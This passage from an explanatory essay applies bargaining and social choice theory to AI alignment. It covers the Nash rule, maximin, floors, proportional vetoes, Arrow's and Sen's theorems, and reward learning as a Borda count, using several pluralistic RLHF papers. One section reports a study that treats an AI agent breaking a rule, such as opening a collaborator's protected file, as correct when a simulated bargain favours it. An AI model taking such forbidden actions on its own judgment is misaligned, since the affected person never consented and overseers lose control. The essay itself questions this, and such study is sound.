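| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 76% X, 24% Y | 8.3, 7.5, 3.5 |
| Egalitarian | Scale invariance | Y | 6, 6, 5 |

The first two choices nearly agree, and neither depends on the units of utility, but the egalitarian choice does. Multiplying Cleo's utilities by ten makes the smallest gain 8 under X and 6 under Y, so the egalitarian choice is now X over Y. Anyone who uses it must believe that a unit of Cleo's utility is worth the same as a unit of Ana's.

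### Utilitarian and egalitarian at once

Some defenders of the Nash rule argue for it without relying on the axioms. A utilitarian, like Harsanyi's impartial chooser, maximises average utility, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever does worst. Both need a common scale for comparing people's utilities. With the wrong scale, the utilitarian may give everything to a person whose numbers happen to be huge, and the egalitarian may give up everything else for a very small gain to someone whose numbers are always tiny.

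We can scale each person's gains so that everyone's gain under the Nash rule is 1. On that scale the Nash choice has the largest total, as we saw. It is also best for whoever does worst, because an option that gave everyone more than 1 would have a larger total. So a utilitarian and an egalitarian would both choose it. Conversely, if on some scale an option has the largest total and gives everyone the same positive gain, it must be the Nash choice, because numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal.

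This result is a good reason to treat the Nash rule as the default when nobody can justify a common scale. But it reconciles the Nash rule with utilitarianism less than it seems to, because the scale comes from the answer itself. Nothing about the three people shows that Cleo's 3.28 matters as much as Ana's 8.57. A utilitarian with independent evidence that Cleo's stakes were ten times higher would have no reason to adopt this scale.

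### The independence objection

Expected utility theory has its own independence axiom, different from Nash's. It requires that anyone who prefers A to B also prefer a lottery between A and some third outcome C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities. The Nash rule violates this axiom. In the medicine case, it rates the two ways of giving out the dose equally but rates a lottery between them above both. By Harsanyi's theorem, any rule that respects unanimous preferences but is not a weighted sum of utilities must also violate the axiom.

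The violation also shows up over time. Suppose Alice and Bob's agent has to choose a city for their new office. The numbers are gains over having no office.

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 3 | 2 |
| York | 2 | 4 |
| Paris | 2 | 10 |

If only Leeds and York are available, the products are 6 and 8, and the agent picks York. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a site in Paris will become available, in which case the agent will take it, and the agent must choose a reserve for the other 20%. With Leeds as the reserve, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.4, for a product of about 18.5. With York, they expect 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. So the agent now picks Leeds. The chance of Paris is the same in both plans, so by the independence axiom it should not have affected the choice.

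Critics say such an agent is easy to exploit. Once Paris falls through, only Leeds and York remain, and the agent preferred York between those two. A trader could let it settle on Leeds and then charge a fee to switch to York.

Defenders answer that the agent would carry out its plan, so it would turn the trader down and never pay the fee. It chose Leeds because Bob already had an excellent chance of getting what he wanted, and that was true whether or not he ended up getting it. On this view, fairness depends on what each person stood to gain across all the possible outcomes.

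More precisely, the agent can apply the Nash rule once, to complete policies, and keep the resulting inverse-gain weights, 1/2.2 for Alice and 1/8.4 for Bob. Under those weights Leeds scores 1.60 and York 1.39, so the agent stays with Leeds after Paris falls through, without having to reason about Paris. Once it adopts the plan, it chooses as an ordinary weighted-sum agent would, except that when options tie it must still carry out the planned lottery. Problems arise only if it reruns the Nash rule after each piece of news.

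The charge of exploitability therefore fails, but a moral disagreement remains. Bob has lost Paris and now gets 2 instead of 4 because he once had a good chance of 10. Many people would rather favour whoever has just had bad luck. If Bob could pay Alice to accept York, both might do better, but the example assumes he can't. As with the cake bet, the plan is easiest to defend when both people accepted it in advance.

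### Training one model for several parties

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one score to them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, show how this can hide a compromise. Half of a population values answers A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data every answer beats every other half of the time, so a single reward model can't tell them apart. If the developers keep a record of which party made which comparison and fit a separate reward for each, the products are 0, 1/4 and 0, and the Nash rule finds B. (A coin toss between A and C would tie with B, but the theorems for this method consider only policies that don't randomise.)

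Their algorithm first estimates the parties' rewards together, assuming that they all depend on a few shared features. For each policy, it then calculates the lowest product of values that is plausible given the data, and it picks the policy for which this product is highest. This stops it from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data about it are thin. Zhong and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times the data. The guarantee assumes that the parties report honestly.

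The fallback is hard to set here because comparisons reveal differences in reward but not where zero lies. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the values positive, and they acknowledge that different constants may lead to different policies. For example, if we add 100 to every number in Ana, Ben and Cleo's table and treat zero as the fallback, the products are about 1.30 million for W, 1.21 million for X and 1.18 million for Y. The rule now picks W, the option it was supposed to exclude. As the constant grows, the product behaves more like an equal-weight sum, so a developer who uses "Nash welfare" without a real fallback loses much of the protection the formula gave Cleo.

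### Sharing a predictor between groups

Han and colleagues apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to groups that must share one predictive model. The fallback is a crude baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. Each group's best outcome is the accuracy it would get from a model fitted to it alone. A shared model gives each group some fraction of the improvement from the fallback to its best outcome, and the method chooses the model that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

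One test used census survey data from 2018 to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. Age was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. A common alternative, minimax regret, minimises the largest gap between any group's error and the lowest error it could have had. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, so white workers would have been better off with the crude average. The bargaining method gave both groups 57%. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature, the two groups' possible improvements were within 25% of each other only 27% of the time.

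Under the Nash rule, switching to a more flexible type of model could leave one group with worse predictions than before. With two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies individual monotonicity, which prevents this as long as the other group's best result stays the same. Both groups get 57% of their largest possible gain, but the non-white workers' error falls by about ten times as much as the white workers' does. Someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally for everyone could object to that. The groups in this study are also only data sets, so "bargaining" describes the mathematics and no one has agreed to anything.

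### Statements that no coalition can block

With many principals, some may form a coalition. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses the Nash rule to choose a lottery over possible statements of a group's view. Suppose two of three people like only statement A and the third likes only B. An equal-weight sum always picks A, while the Nash rule picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so each person in effect controls a third of the probability.

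Blair and Larson use the core as their standard of fairness. Under this standard, each coalition could assign a share of the probability proportional to its size, so any third of the group could assign a third of the probability as it liked, leaving the rest unused. A lottery is in the core if no coalition could use its share to make at least one member better off and none worse off. The equal-weight sum fails this test because the third person would be better off putting a third of the probability on B.

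The inverse-gain weights explain why the Nash lottery always passes. They rescale utilities so that everyone gets 1 from the Nash lottery, and the n people's utilities then total at most n under any other lottery. For a third of the people to do as well with a third of the probability, each would need at least 3 from a full lottery. Their utilities alone would then total at least n, so if any of them did strictly better, the total would exceed n, which is impossible. The same reasoning covers coalitions of every size.

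Blair and Larson tested this with simulated participants and a toy language of 81 possible statements, built from three choices at each of four steps. As they made the participants more polarised, coalitions could improve more and more on a uniform lottery and on the equal-weight choice, but never on the Nash lottery, as the theorem implies. The method estimates a person's utility for a statement from the probability that a language model prompted with their opinion would write it, so whether the guarantee protects real people depends on how accurate these estimates are. When Blair and Larson compared a score of this kind with 42 people's own ratings of statements about abortion, the correlation was somewhat low even when the prompt included each person's full opinion. The number of possible statements also grows rapidly with length, so for longer texts the agent has to work with a restricted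 set, and the guarantee covers only coalitions that choose from that set.

### Simulating the bargain

Often the affected people can't negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system should then estimate the deal they would have struck, ideally the one with the largest product of gains. Because finding that deal takes a lot of computation, the system should choose case by case between a full simulation and a simpler method, such as following a rule, by weighing the expected product against the computation each method needs. This reintroduces the problem of units, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the product by ten but leaves the amount of computation unchanged, so it could change which method the system chooses.

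They tested the idea on 240 cases in which an AI agent considers breaking a rule, for example by opening a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator nobody can reach. In the 120 easy cases, the rule and the simulated bargain led to the same decision. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first came in between, and this instruction helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

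The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they used the answer that a simulated bargain would reach. The near-perfect score therefore shows that models can reason this way when told to, not that the absent collaborator would have agreed. Nash's bargainers could protect themselves by refusing, but a person whose consent is only simulated has no such protection if the simulation is wrong.

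## The protection view: no one may be ruined

When an agent only simulates people's consent, they can't refuse a bad deal, so the agent's rule has to protect them. The agent can give priority to whoever is worst off, guarantee everyone a minimum, or let each group of principals strike out some options. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, all three approaches exclude W, but they don't all lead to the same replacement.

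### Priority to the worst-off

The maximin rule chooses the option under which the worst-off principal does best. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it picks Y, as the egalitarian solution did. No lottery does better, because Cleo can't get more than 5.

Maximin ranks options only by how well the worst-off person does. If the agent could also choose an option worth 5 to each of the three, maximin would rank it equal to Y, although Ana and Ben prefer Y and Cleo is indifferent. Leximin, a refinement that Amartya Sen proposed, would pick Y because it breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

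The best-known argument for this kind of priority comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people who choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, in a similar position, assumes an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls denies that the choosers have any basis for such probabilities. They choose once, for life, so he thinks they would make sure they could accept even the worst position. He also objects that adding up utilities treats many people as if they were one. For example, Cleo gets none of the 40 that Ana and Ben gain from W.

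Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society and measured how people fare by resources such as income and opportunities, not by utility. Applying maximin to the utilities or rewards of a single AI system's users therefore goes well beyond what he argued.

Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) describes a person with a disability who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person does. Someone who wants the largest total utility would give more of the income to the other person, because it does more good there. The person with the disability, who was already worse off, would then also be poorer.

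Priority can be a matter of degree. Zhong and colleagues describe a family of welfare measures that raise each gain to a power α, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/α. When α is 1, the measure is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is a form of the Nash rule. As α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smallest gain. The formula requires positive gains, so it applies only to X and Y.

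| α | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 6.67 | 5.67 | X |
| 0 (Nash) | 6.00 | 5.65 | X |
| −1 | 5.27 | 5.63 | Y |
| −∞ (maximin) | 3 | 5 | Y |

The choice changes at an α of about −0.5, so one can prefer Y to X without going all the way to maximin.

### Training a model for its least satisfied group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to language models. They begin with a result about standard RLHF, which fits one reward to everybody's comparisons. They compare what a group gets from the resulting model with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone, and prove that the shortfall is at least

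C × ε × (1 − η).

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of other groups, and C is a constant that depends on the training set-up. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so if they make up 80% and 20% of the population, the minority's minimum shortfall is four times the majority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result because no single reward can serve such groups perfectly. But no single policy can either, if the groups' ideal policies differ. The theorem shows that standard RLHF must fall short, and that the minimum shortfall is larger for small groups. It doesn't show that maximin avoids this shortfall.

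The algorithm first sorts the annotators into groups, because developers may not know which group each annotator belongs to. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their picks. It then refits each model to the picks of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Next, it trains the language model. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

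In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These preferences were fairly easy to reconcile, since a review can be both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as the annotator. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many users, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than chance for the smaller group. The researchers then trained language models for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original Tulu2-7B's. The table shows how often the new model won by the standards of the second group in each pair, which is the smaller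 group when the split is 10:1.

| Training method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 split | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Single reward, equal split | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The first group lost almost nothing. A single-reward model served it better than MaxMin-RLHF in only three of twelve comparisons, and by about one point at most. MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from evenly split users, so the fairer baseline is the single-reward model trained on an equal split. Against that baseline, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

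Later work supports moving away from a pooled reward. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds, in controlled data, that averaging serves minority groups less well. Blair and Larson searched for a single consensus statement with a maximin goal, and the worst-off participant fared better than under methods without such a search.

Maximin also has a weakness, because it can only help a group whose wishes the system has learned. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's average score was 0.673 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%. A model trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. Their method, which learns shared features from everyone's comparisons and only a small extra part from each group's own, scored 0.725 and 0.687 respectively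 with 20% and 1% minorities.

On school maths problems, where the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, the new method did better when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less (0.310 against 0.239 at 1%), but worse at 15% and 20% (0.270 against 0.296 at 20%). Borrowing from the majority probably helps a group that has little data and hurts it once it has enough. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the data needed to identify the worst-off group. The bound grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between groups, so halving the gap multiplies it by about 16.

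### A principal who is hard to please

Suppose a new option gives Ana and Ben 100 each and Cleo 4.9. Maximin still picks Y, so Ana and Ben each give up 94 to get Cleo another 0.1. Similarly, if one group's reward stays lowest whatever the model does, MaxMin-RLHF will train for that group at every step, and the others will benefit only by accident. Maximin also gives people a reason to seem worse off than they are.

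One reply, in the spirit of Rawls, is that people are responsible for their own tastes. If the agent compares resources instead of satisfaction, someone who is content only with champagne has no claim to a larger income. This works for money, but the equivalent resource is hard to identify when a chatbot answers a question.

Another reply is to give the worst-off less than absolute priority. At an α of −1, the new option scores 13.4 and Y scores 5.6. Cleo's position then no longer keeps the others from doing better, though Y still beats X.

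One could also measure each principal's gain against the most that principal could get, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Someone whose numbers are low under every option then gets no extra priority. But the person with the disability in Sen's example loses her priority too, because an agent that sees only the numbers can't tell her from the person who wants champagne. She gets less from every income, but on the new scale she no longer looks worse off.

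### Floors and what they cost

A floor gives each principal a claim up to a certain level and none beyond it. A floor set at the fallback excludes W and leaves the choice among X, Y and Z to some other rule. Maximizing the total then selects X, and maximin selects Y.

The main advantage of a floor is that nobody has to compare Cleo's loss with Ana's gain. A floor also rules out W however much Ana and Ben gain, which no fixed weight for Cleo can do. The agent only needs to know where ruin begins for each principal, though that may be hard to determine.

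This kind of protection can leave everyone expecting less. In the cake bet from Critch and Russell, either Alice or Bob always ends up with nothing. With a floor that rules this out, the robot has to halve the cake, so each of them expects 20 instead of 27, about a quarter less.

A weaker floor reduces expected utility by less. Suppose that after the robot has seen the colour, the person who lost the bet must still have an expected utility of at least f. The robot can guarantee this with the smallest loss by halving the cake with probability f/20 and otherwise giving it all to the winner. Before the robot looks, Alice and Bob then each have an expected utility of 27 − 0.35f, so a floor of 10 lowers it by 3.5 for each of them.

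Someone who thinks the agent shouldn't take such bets won't mind these drawbacks. If red and green are in fact equally likely, always halving the cake leaves Alice and Bob each better off by 5.

It may also be impossible to meet everyone's floor at once. X gives Ana at least 8, and Y gives Cleo at least 4, but nothing does both. If Cleo is to expect 4, Ana can expect at most 7.5, from an even lottery between X and Y. Defenders can answer that floors set at each person's fallback can always be met together, as long as the agent can still choose "no agreement". With higher floors, the agent needs a second rule for when it can't meet them all, such as minimizing the largest shortfall, which is a form of maximin.

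### Good averages and actual disasters

A floor on expected utility can still allow a disaster. If the agent maximises the expected total while keeping everyone's expected utility at or above the fallback, it will choose W with probability 3/13 and X otherwise. This raises the expected total to 22.3, from 20 for X alone, but gives Cleo almost a one in four chance of getting −10.

MaxMin-RLHF has the same gap. It protects each group's average reward over many prompts, and a good average can include a few terrible answers. *APPA* (2026), which presents a more recent method for training on feedback from several groups, reports the lowest group score as well as the average, but each group's score is an average over all the test questions.

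The obvious fix is to apply the floor to every possible outcome, which rules out any chance of W. Taken literally, this would let a real agent do almost nothing, because almost every action has some tiny chance of ruining someone. A workable version limits the probability of ruin, but someone has to choose the limit.

Floors on expected utility are still useful when there isn't enough to go round, as with the single dose of medicine. It seems sensible to protect people's chances in such cases, and to limit the probability of the bad outcome when the danger is something like bankruptcy.

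### A veto in proportion to size

Another form of protection uses only rankings. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a society of 100 people. Sixty of them rank option *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, and forty rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* last. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would keep opposing *b*. If they are meeting times, choosing *a* leaves the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the fighting.

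For cases where the minority matters, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 giving each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. With m options and n voters, a group of size s may block up to ⌈ms/n⌉ − 1 options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. A group can defeat an option if, by blocking no more than that number, it can leave only options that all its members prefer to it. The options that no group can defeat form the proportional veto core.

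In the society of 100, the forty can block ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 option. They block a, because they prefer both remaining options, b and c, to it. The sixty can likewise block c, which leaves only b.

Ana, Ben and Cleo have four options, so one person can strike out one option, two people can strike out two, and all three can strike out three. Cleo strikes out W because she prefers everything else. Either Ana or Ben can strike out Z for the same reason. Together, Ana and Ben can also defeat Y by striking out Y and Z, which leaves W and X, both of which they prefer to Y. To defeat X, they would have to strike out three options and leave only W, but they can strike out only two. Cleo would also have to strike out three, leaving only Y, but she can strike out only one. No other group agrees on anything better than X, so X is the only option left.

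Moulin proved that at least one option always survives. The proof is short when there is one more option than there are voters, as here. The voters take turns, and each strikes out the remaining option they like least, until one option is left. If some group of s people could defeat this winner, then at most s options, including the winner, would lie outside the set of options they all prefer to it. But each member struck out a different option that they liked less than the winner. Those s options and the winner all lie outside the set, which makes s + 1 and contradicts the limit of s.

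The veto avoids two of the problems with maximin. Rescaling Cleo's utilities doesn't affect her ranking, and however hard she is to please, she can block only one option. But this also means her veto is no stronger against an option that would bankrupt her than against one she mildly dislikes.

The veto also protects groups more than individuals. With 100 voters and four options, it takes 26 people to block one option. A single user of a public chatbot has no veto, however badly an answer would hurt them.

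Even Cleo's veto depends on the list of options. If we remove Z, which nobody wanted, there are three options for three people, so one person can block ⌈1⌉ − 1 = 0 options. Cleo loses her veto, and the core now contains both W and X. Whoever draws up the list can therefore weaken a minority's protection without changing its votes.

The core is often large as well. Ianovski and Kondratev show that when many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains half of the options on average. The agent then needs another rule to choose among them.

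### Vetoes over infinitely many options

Measuring options by probability instead of counting them makes vetoes depend less on a particular list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) does this for statements of a group's shared view. A group that makes up a share t of the population can block a statement if another statement, drawn at random from a language model, has a probability greater than 1 − t of being one that all the group's members like better. (A small tolerance, ε, makes blocking slightly harder.) Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Any group slightly larger than 1% of the population can then block the insult if all its members prefer the summary.

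Their algorithm samples statements and voters, and the number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε². They prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In tests with preferences generated by ChatGPT, their algorithm found statements that were in the core or close to it, while plurality voting sometimes picked statements far from it. Language models that wrote their own compromise also did well, except when they were poorly tuned to the population. Someone still has to choose the distribution of statements, which Chooi and colleagues say must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

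*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures sets of policies by volume instead. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action there. The points for all policies form a polytope. A group with a share t of the principals can block a policy if its members all prefer every policy in some set that fills slightly more than 1 − t of the polytope's volume.

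To find a policy that no group can block, the n principals take turns cutting the policies they like least from the set of possible policies. Each cut removes slightly less than 1/n of the set's original volume. For example, if a robot divides its time between Alice's warehouse and Bob's, the possible policies form a line from "all Alice" to "all Bob". Alice cuts off nearly half the line at Bob's end, Bob cuts off nearly half at Alice's end, and what remains is close to an even split. With more principals, more may remain. The agent then puts everyone's results on a scale from 0 to 1 and picks the remaining policy with the largest total.

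Using the same measure, Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every principal prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies by volume. No higher floor can be guaranteed in every case. With three actions and three principals who each want to avoid a different one, the best the agent can do for all of them is to choose an action at random, and each principal then prefers the agent's policy to 4/9 of the others. With more actions and principals, this figure falls towards 1/e. A much higher floor is often possible, so Alamdari and colleagues also give an algorithm, max-quantile, that searches for the highest floor every principal can have at once.

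They tested max-quantile, but not the veto, on a simulated system that inspects five warehouses one at a time to prevent accidents. Each principal cared about certain warehouses, and the researchers multiplied the principals' penalties for accidents by different factors. The table gives the Gini index of the results, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Five principals, one warehouse each | Ten principals, random sets of warehouses |
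|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Largest total | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Leximin did badly here because it compared the raw penalties. A principal with a large multiplier tends to look worst off, so the agent keeps serving that principal at the others' expense. But the index used everyone's results rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which assumes that the multipliers are meaningless. If a principal's penalties were large because an accident in its warehouse would kill people, leximin would have been right to put that warehouse first, and the index would have rated this as unfair.

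## The voting view: rely on rankings, not on strength of preference

Supporters of voting ask people only to rank the options, which avoids disputes over units like the one about the warehouse penalties. Cleo's ranking is Y, X, Z, W whatever units are used.

Rankings are also easy to collect. Halpern and colleagues point out that people are far better at recognising good behaviour than at defining it, so it makes sense to show annotators two finished answers and ask which is better. This doesn't prove that comparing answers is more reliable than scoring each out of ten, but scores bring back the problem of units, since one annotator's 7 may be another's 9.

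Conitzer and colleagues suggest judging any kind of feedback by whether people find it natural to give, whether it reveals what they value, and whether developers can train a system on it. Comparisons are natural to give and easy to train on, but they reveal less about what people value because a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

Conitzer and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should stop deciding ad hoc whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it, and should use social choice theory instead. They expect this to make systems fairer and more acceptable to the public, and to reduce factual mistakes because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They also acknowledge that naive ways of combining rankings can give irrational results, a problem social choice theorists have studied since the 1950s.

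### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns everyone's rankings into one ranking for the group. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

- Consistency: for every possible set of individual rankings, the rule compares every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
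- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: there is no single person whose every preference the group's ranking follows, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all four. (Nash's axiom of independence has the same name but is a different condition, about what happens when some options disappear.)

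The 23 ballots from Conitzer and colleagues, which give three different winners under three voting methods, show where the difficulty lies.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence. But 12 of the 23 voters prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle and there is no consistent ranking. The Borda count always produces one. With two points for a first place and one for a second, C gets 25, B gets 24 and A gets 20. If every voter then moves C to the bottom of the ballot but keeps A and B in the same order, A gets 35 points and B gets 34. The group's ranking of A and B has reversed, so the Borda count violates independence.

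The theorem therefore rules out a general method that uses only rankings and compares each pair of options separately. It doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary. Many sets of ballots contain no circle, and the theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of utilities, which uses more than rankings.

### Is alignment to everyone impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule is uniquely right for training a model democratically with RLHF. He bases his stronger conclusion, that RLHF can't align a model with everyone, on a theorem by Amartya Sen.

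Sen's theorem is about privacy. Suppose at least two people each have the right to decide between two options that concern only them. Sen proved that no rule can respect these rights for every set of rankings and also never choose an option when everyone prefers another. His example is a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that the lewd man reads it. The lewd man's first choice is that the prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. The prude's right rules out making him read it, and the lewd man's right rules out nobody reading it. The only option left is that the lewd man reads it, but unanimity rules that out because both men would rather the prude read it.

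Sen proved only that some sets of preferences cause a conflict, so Mishra goes too far in inferring that a model trained on everyone's feedback will always violate someone's private preferences. The preferences in Mishra's own example don't cause a conflict. One annotator ranks three statements about a political party in the order "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and another in the order "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". The first has the right to decide between "fascist" and "complicated", and the second between "not fascist" and "complicated". The model can choose "not fascist" without violating either right, and there is no other statement that both annotators prefer.

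A chatbot also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If each user cares only about their own answers, it can respect each user's private preferences separately. Sen's conflict returns when people care about what the chatbot tells others, just as each reader in his example cares about what the other reads.

Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual response to Arrow's theorem is to weaken independence and let the group's choice between A and B depend partly on other options. This allows many reasonable rules. Mishra's practical advice still applies despite these objections. If several rules are defensible and give different results, developers should disclose which one they use.

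### Reward learning is already a vote

Developers usually think of fitting a reward model as estimating how good each answer is, but in the simplest case they are also running a Borda count.

For one prompt with a list of possible answers, an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the list, counting a draw of the same answer as a tie. When every answer is equally likely to be drawn, Borda scores give the same order as counting points. The theorem is that if the developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score r, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers exactly by Borda score.

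The proof is short. If an answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering its score does. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted and actual win rates are equal:

Borda(y) = the average, over answers z drawn from the list, of 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises when r(y) rises. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

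For Ana, Ben and Cleo, a first place is worth 3 points and a last place 0.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Borda points | Rivals it beats by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| X | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

W and X tie. X is nobody's favourite, but it scores this well because everyone ranks it second. Supporters of the Borda count like that it favours such compromises. Critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

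Real reward models don't fit the theorem exactly, because a network scores all answers with the same parameters and can't adjust one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. The best-fitting model of this kind can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers, which an ordinary Borda count never does.

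### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count's dependence on other options matters a great deal for language models because they can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways. Adding new versions of an answer can make any of W, X or Y win, even if nobody changes their mind about those three. Suppose someone adds a second version of W, which everyone ranks just below the original. W then beats X by 9 points to 7. If they add a second version of X instead, X wins by 9 to 8. If they add two more versions of Y, Y wins with 11 points against 10 each for W and X.

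The number of versions of an answer in the training data depends largely on how the developers sampled and filtered them. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who place answers in a space where similar ones lie close together. Each answer gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer on the list, so ten paraphrases split roughly the weight that one answer would have had. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards, provided that people's preferences change gradually across the space. Someone still has to decide which answers count as similar, because two answers with opposite meanings may differ by a single "not".

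Developers often take another step that changes the voting rule, though they may think of it as cleaning the data. They treat disagreement about a pair of answers as noise and keep only the majority's choice. Each answer then beats each rival either always or never, so its Borda score is the number of rivals it beats. Ranking answers by that number is the Copeland rule. In our example, it breaks the tie in favour of W, the option that ruins Cleo, because W beats three rivals and X beats two.

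### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every rival by majority. The 23 ballots have none. One way to handle a circle of majorities is to choose a maximal lottery, which is a lottery that no other lottery beats. To compare two lotteries, we draw an option from each and find the share of voters who prefer the first option to the second. A maximal lottery wins at least half of the votes, on average, against every other lottery.

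On those ballots, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11, so C gets the smallest probability even though it is the Borda winner. Against a rival that always picks B, the lottery gains an average of 3/11 × 1 votes from picking A and loses 1/11 × 3 from picking C, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against a rival that always picks A or one that always picks C.

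Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model of how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than fitting one score per answer. They then set up a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and compete to produce the answer people prefer. A policy that no opponent can beat on average is a Nash equilibrium of this game. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, this policy is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers train the policy against versions of itself and include such a penalty.

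Exact copies of an option don't affect a maximal lottery, because they share the probability that the original had. Near-copies can still affect it, however close they are, according to Halpern and colleagues. The method also has an odd defect in that an option can lose probability when a voter ranks it higher. Suppose one of the two voters who rank the options C, B, A switches to C, A, B. A now beats B by 3 votes, but A's probability falls from 3/11 to 3/13, because B's heavier defeat makes C a safer choice, and C beats A.

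When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always picks it, so Nash learning chooses W.

### How much average utility can a vote lose?

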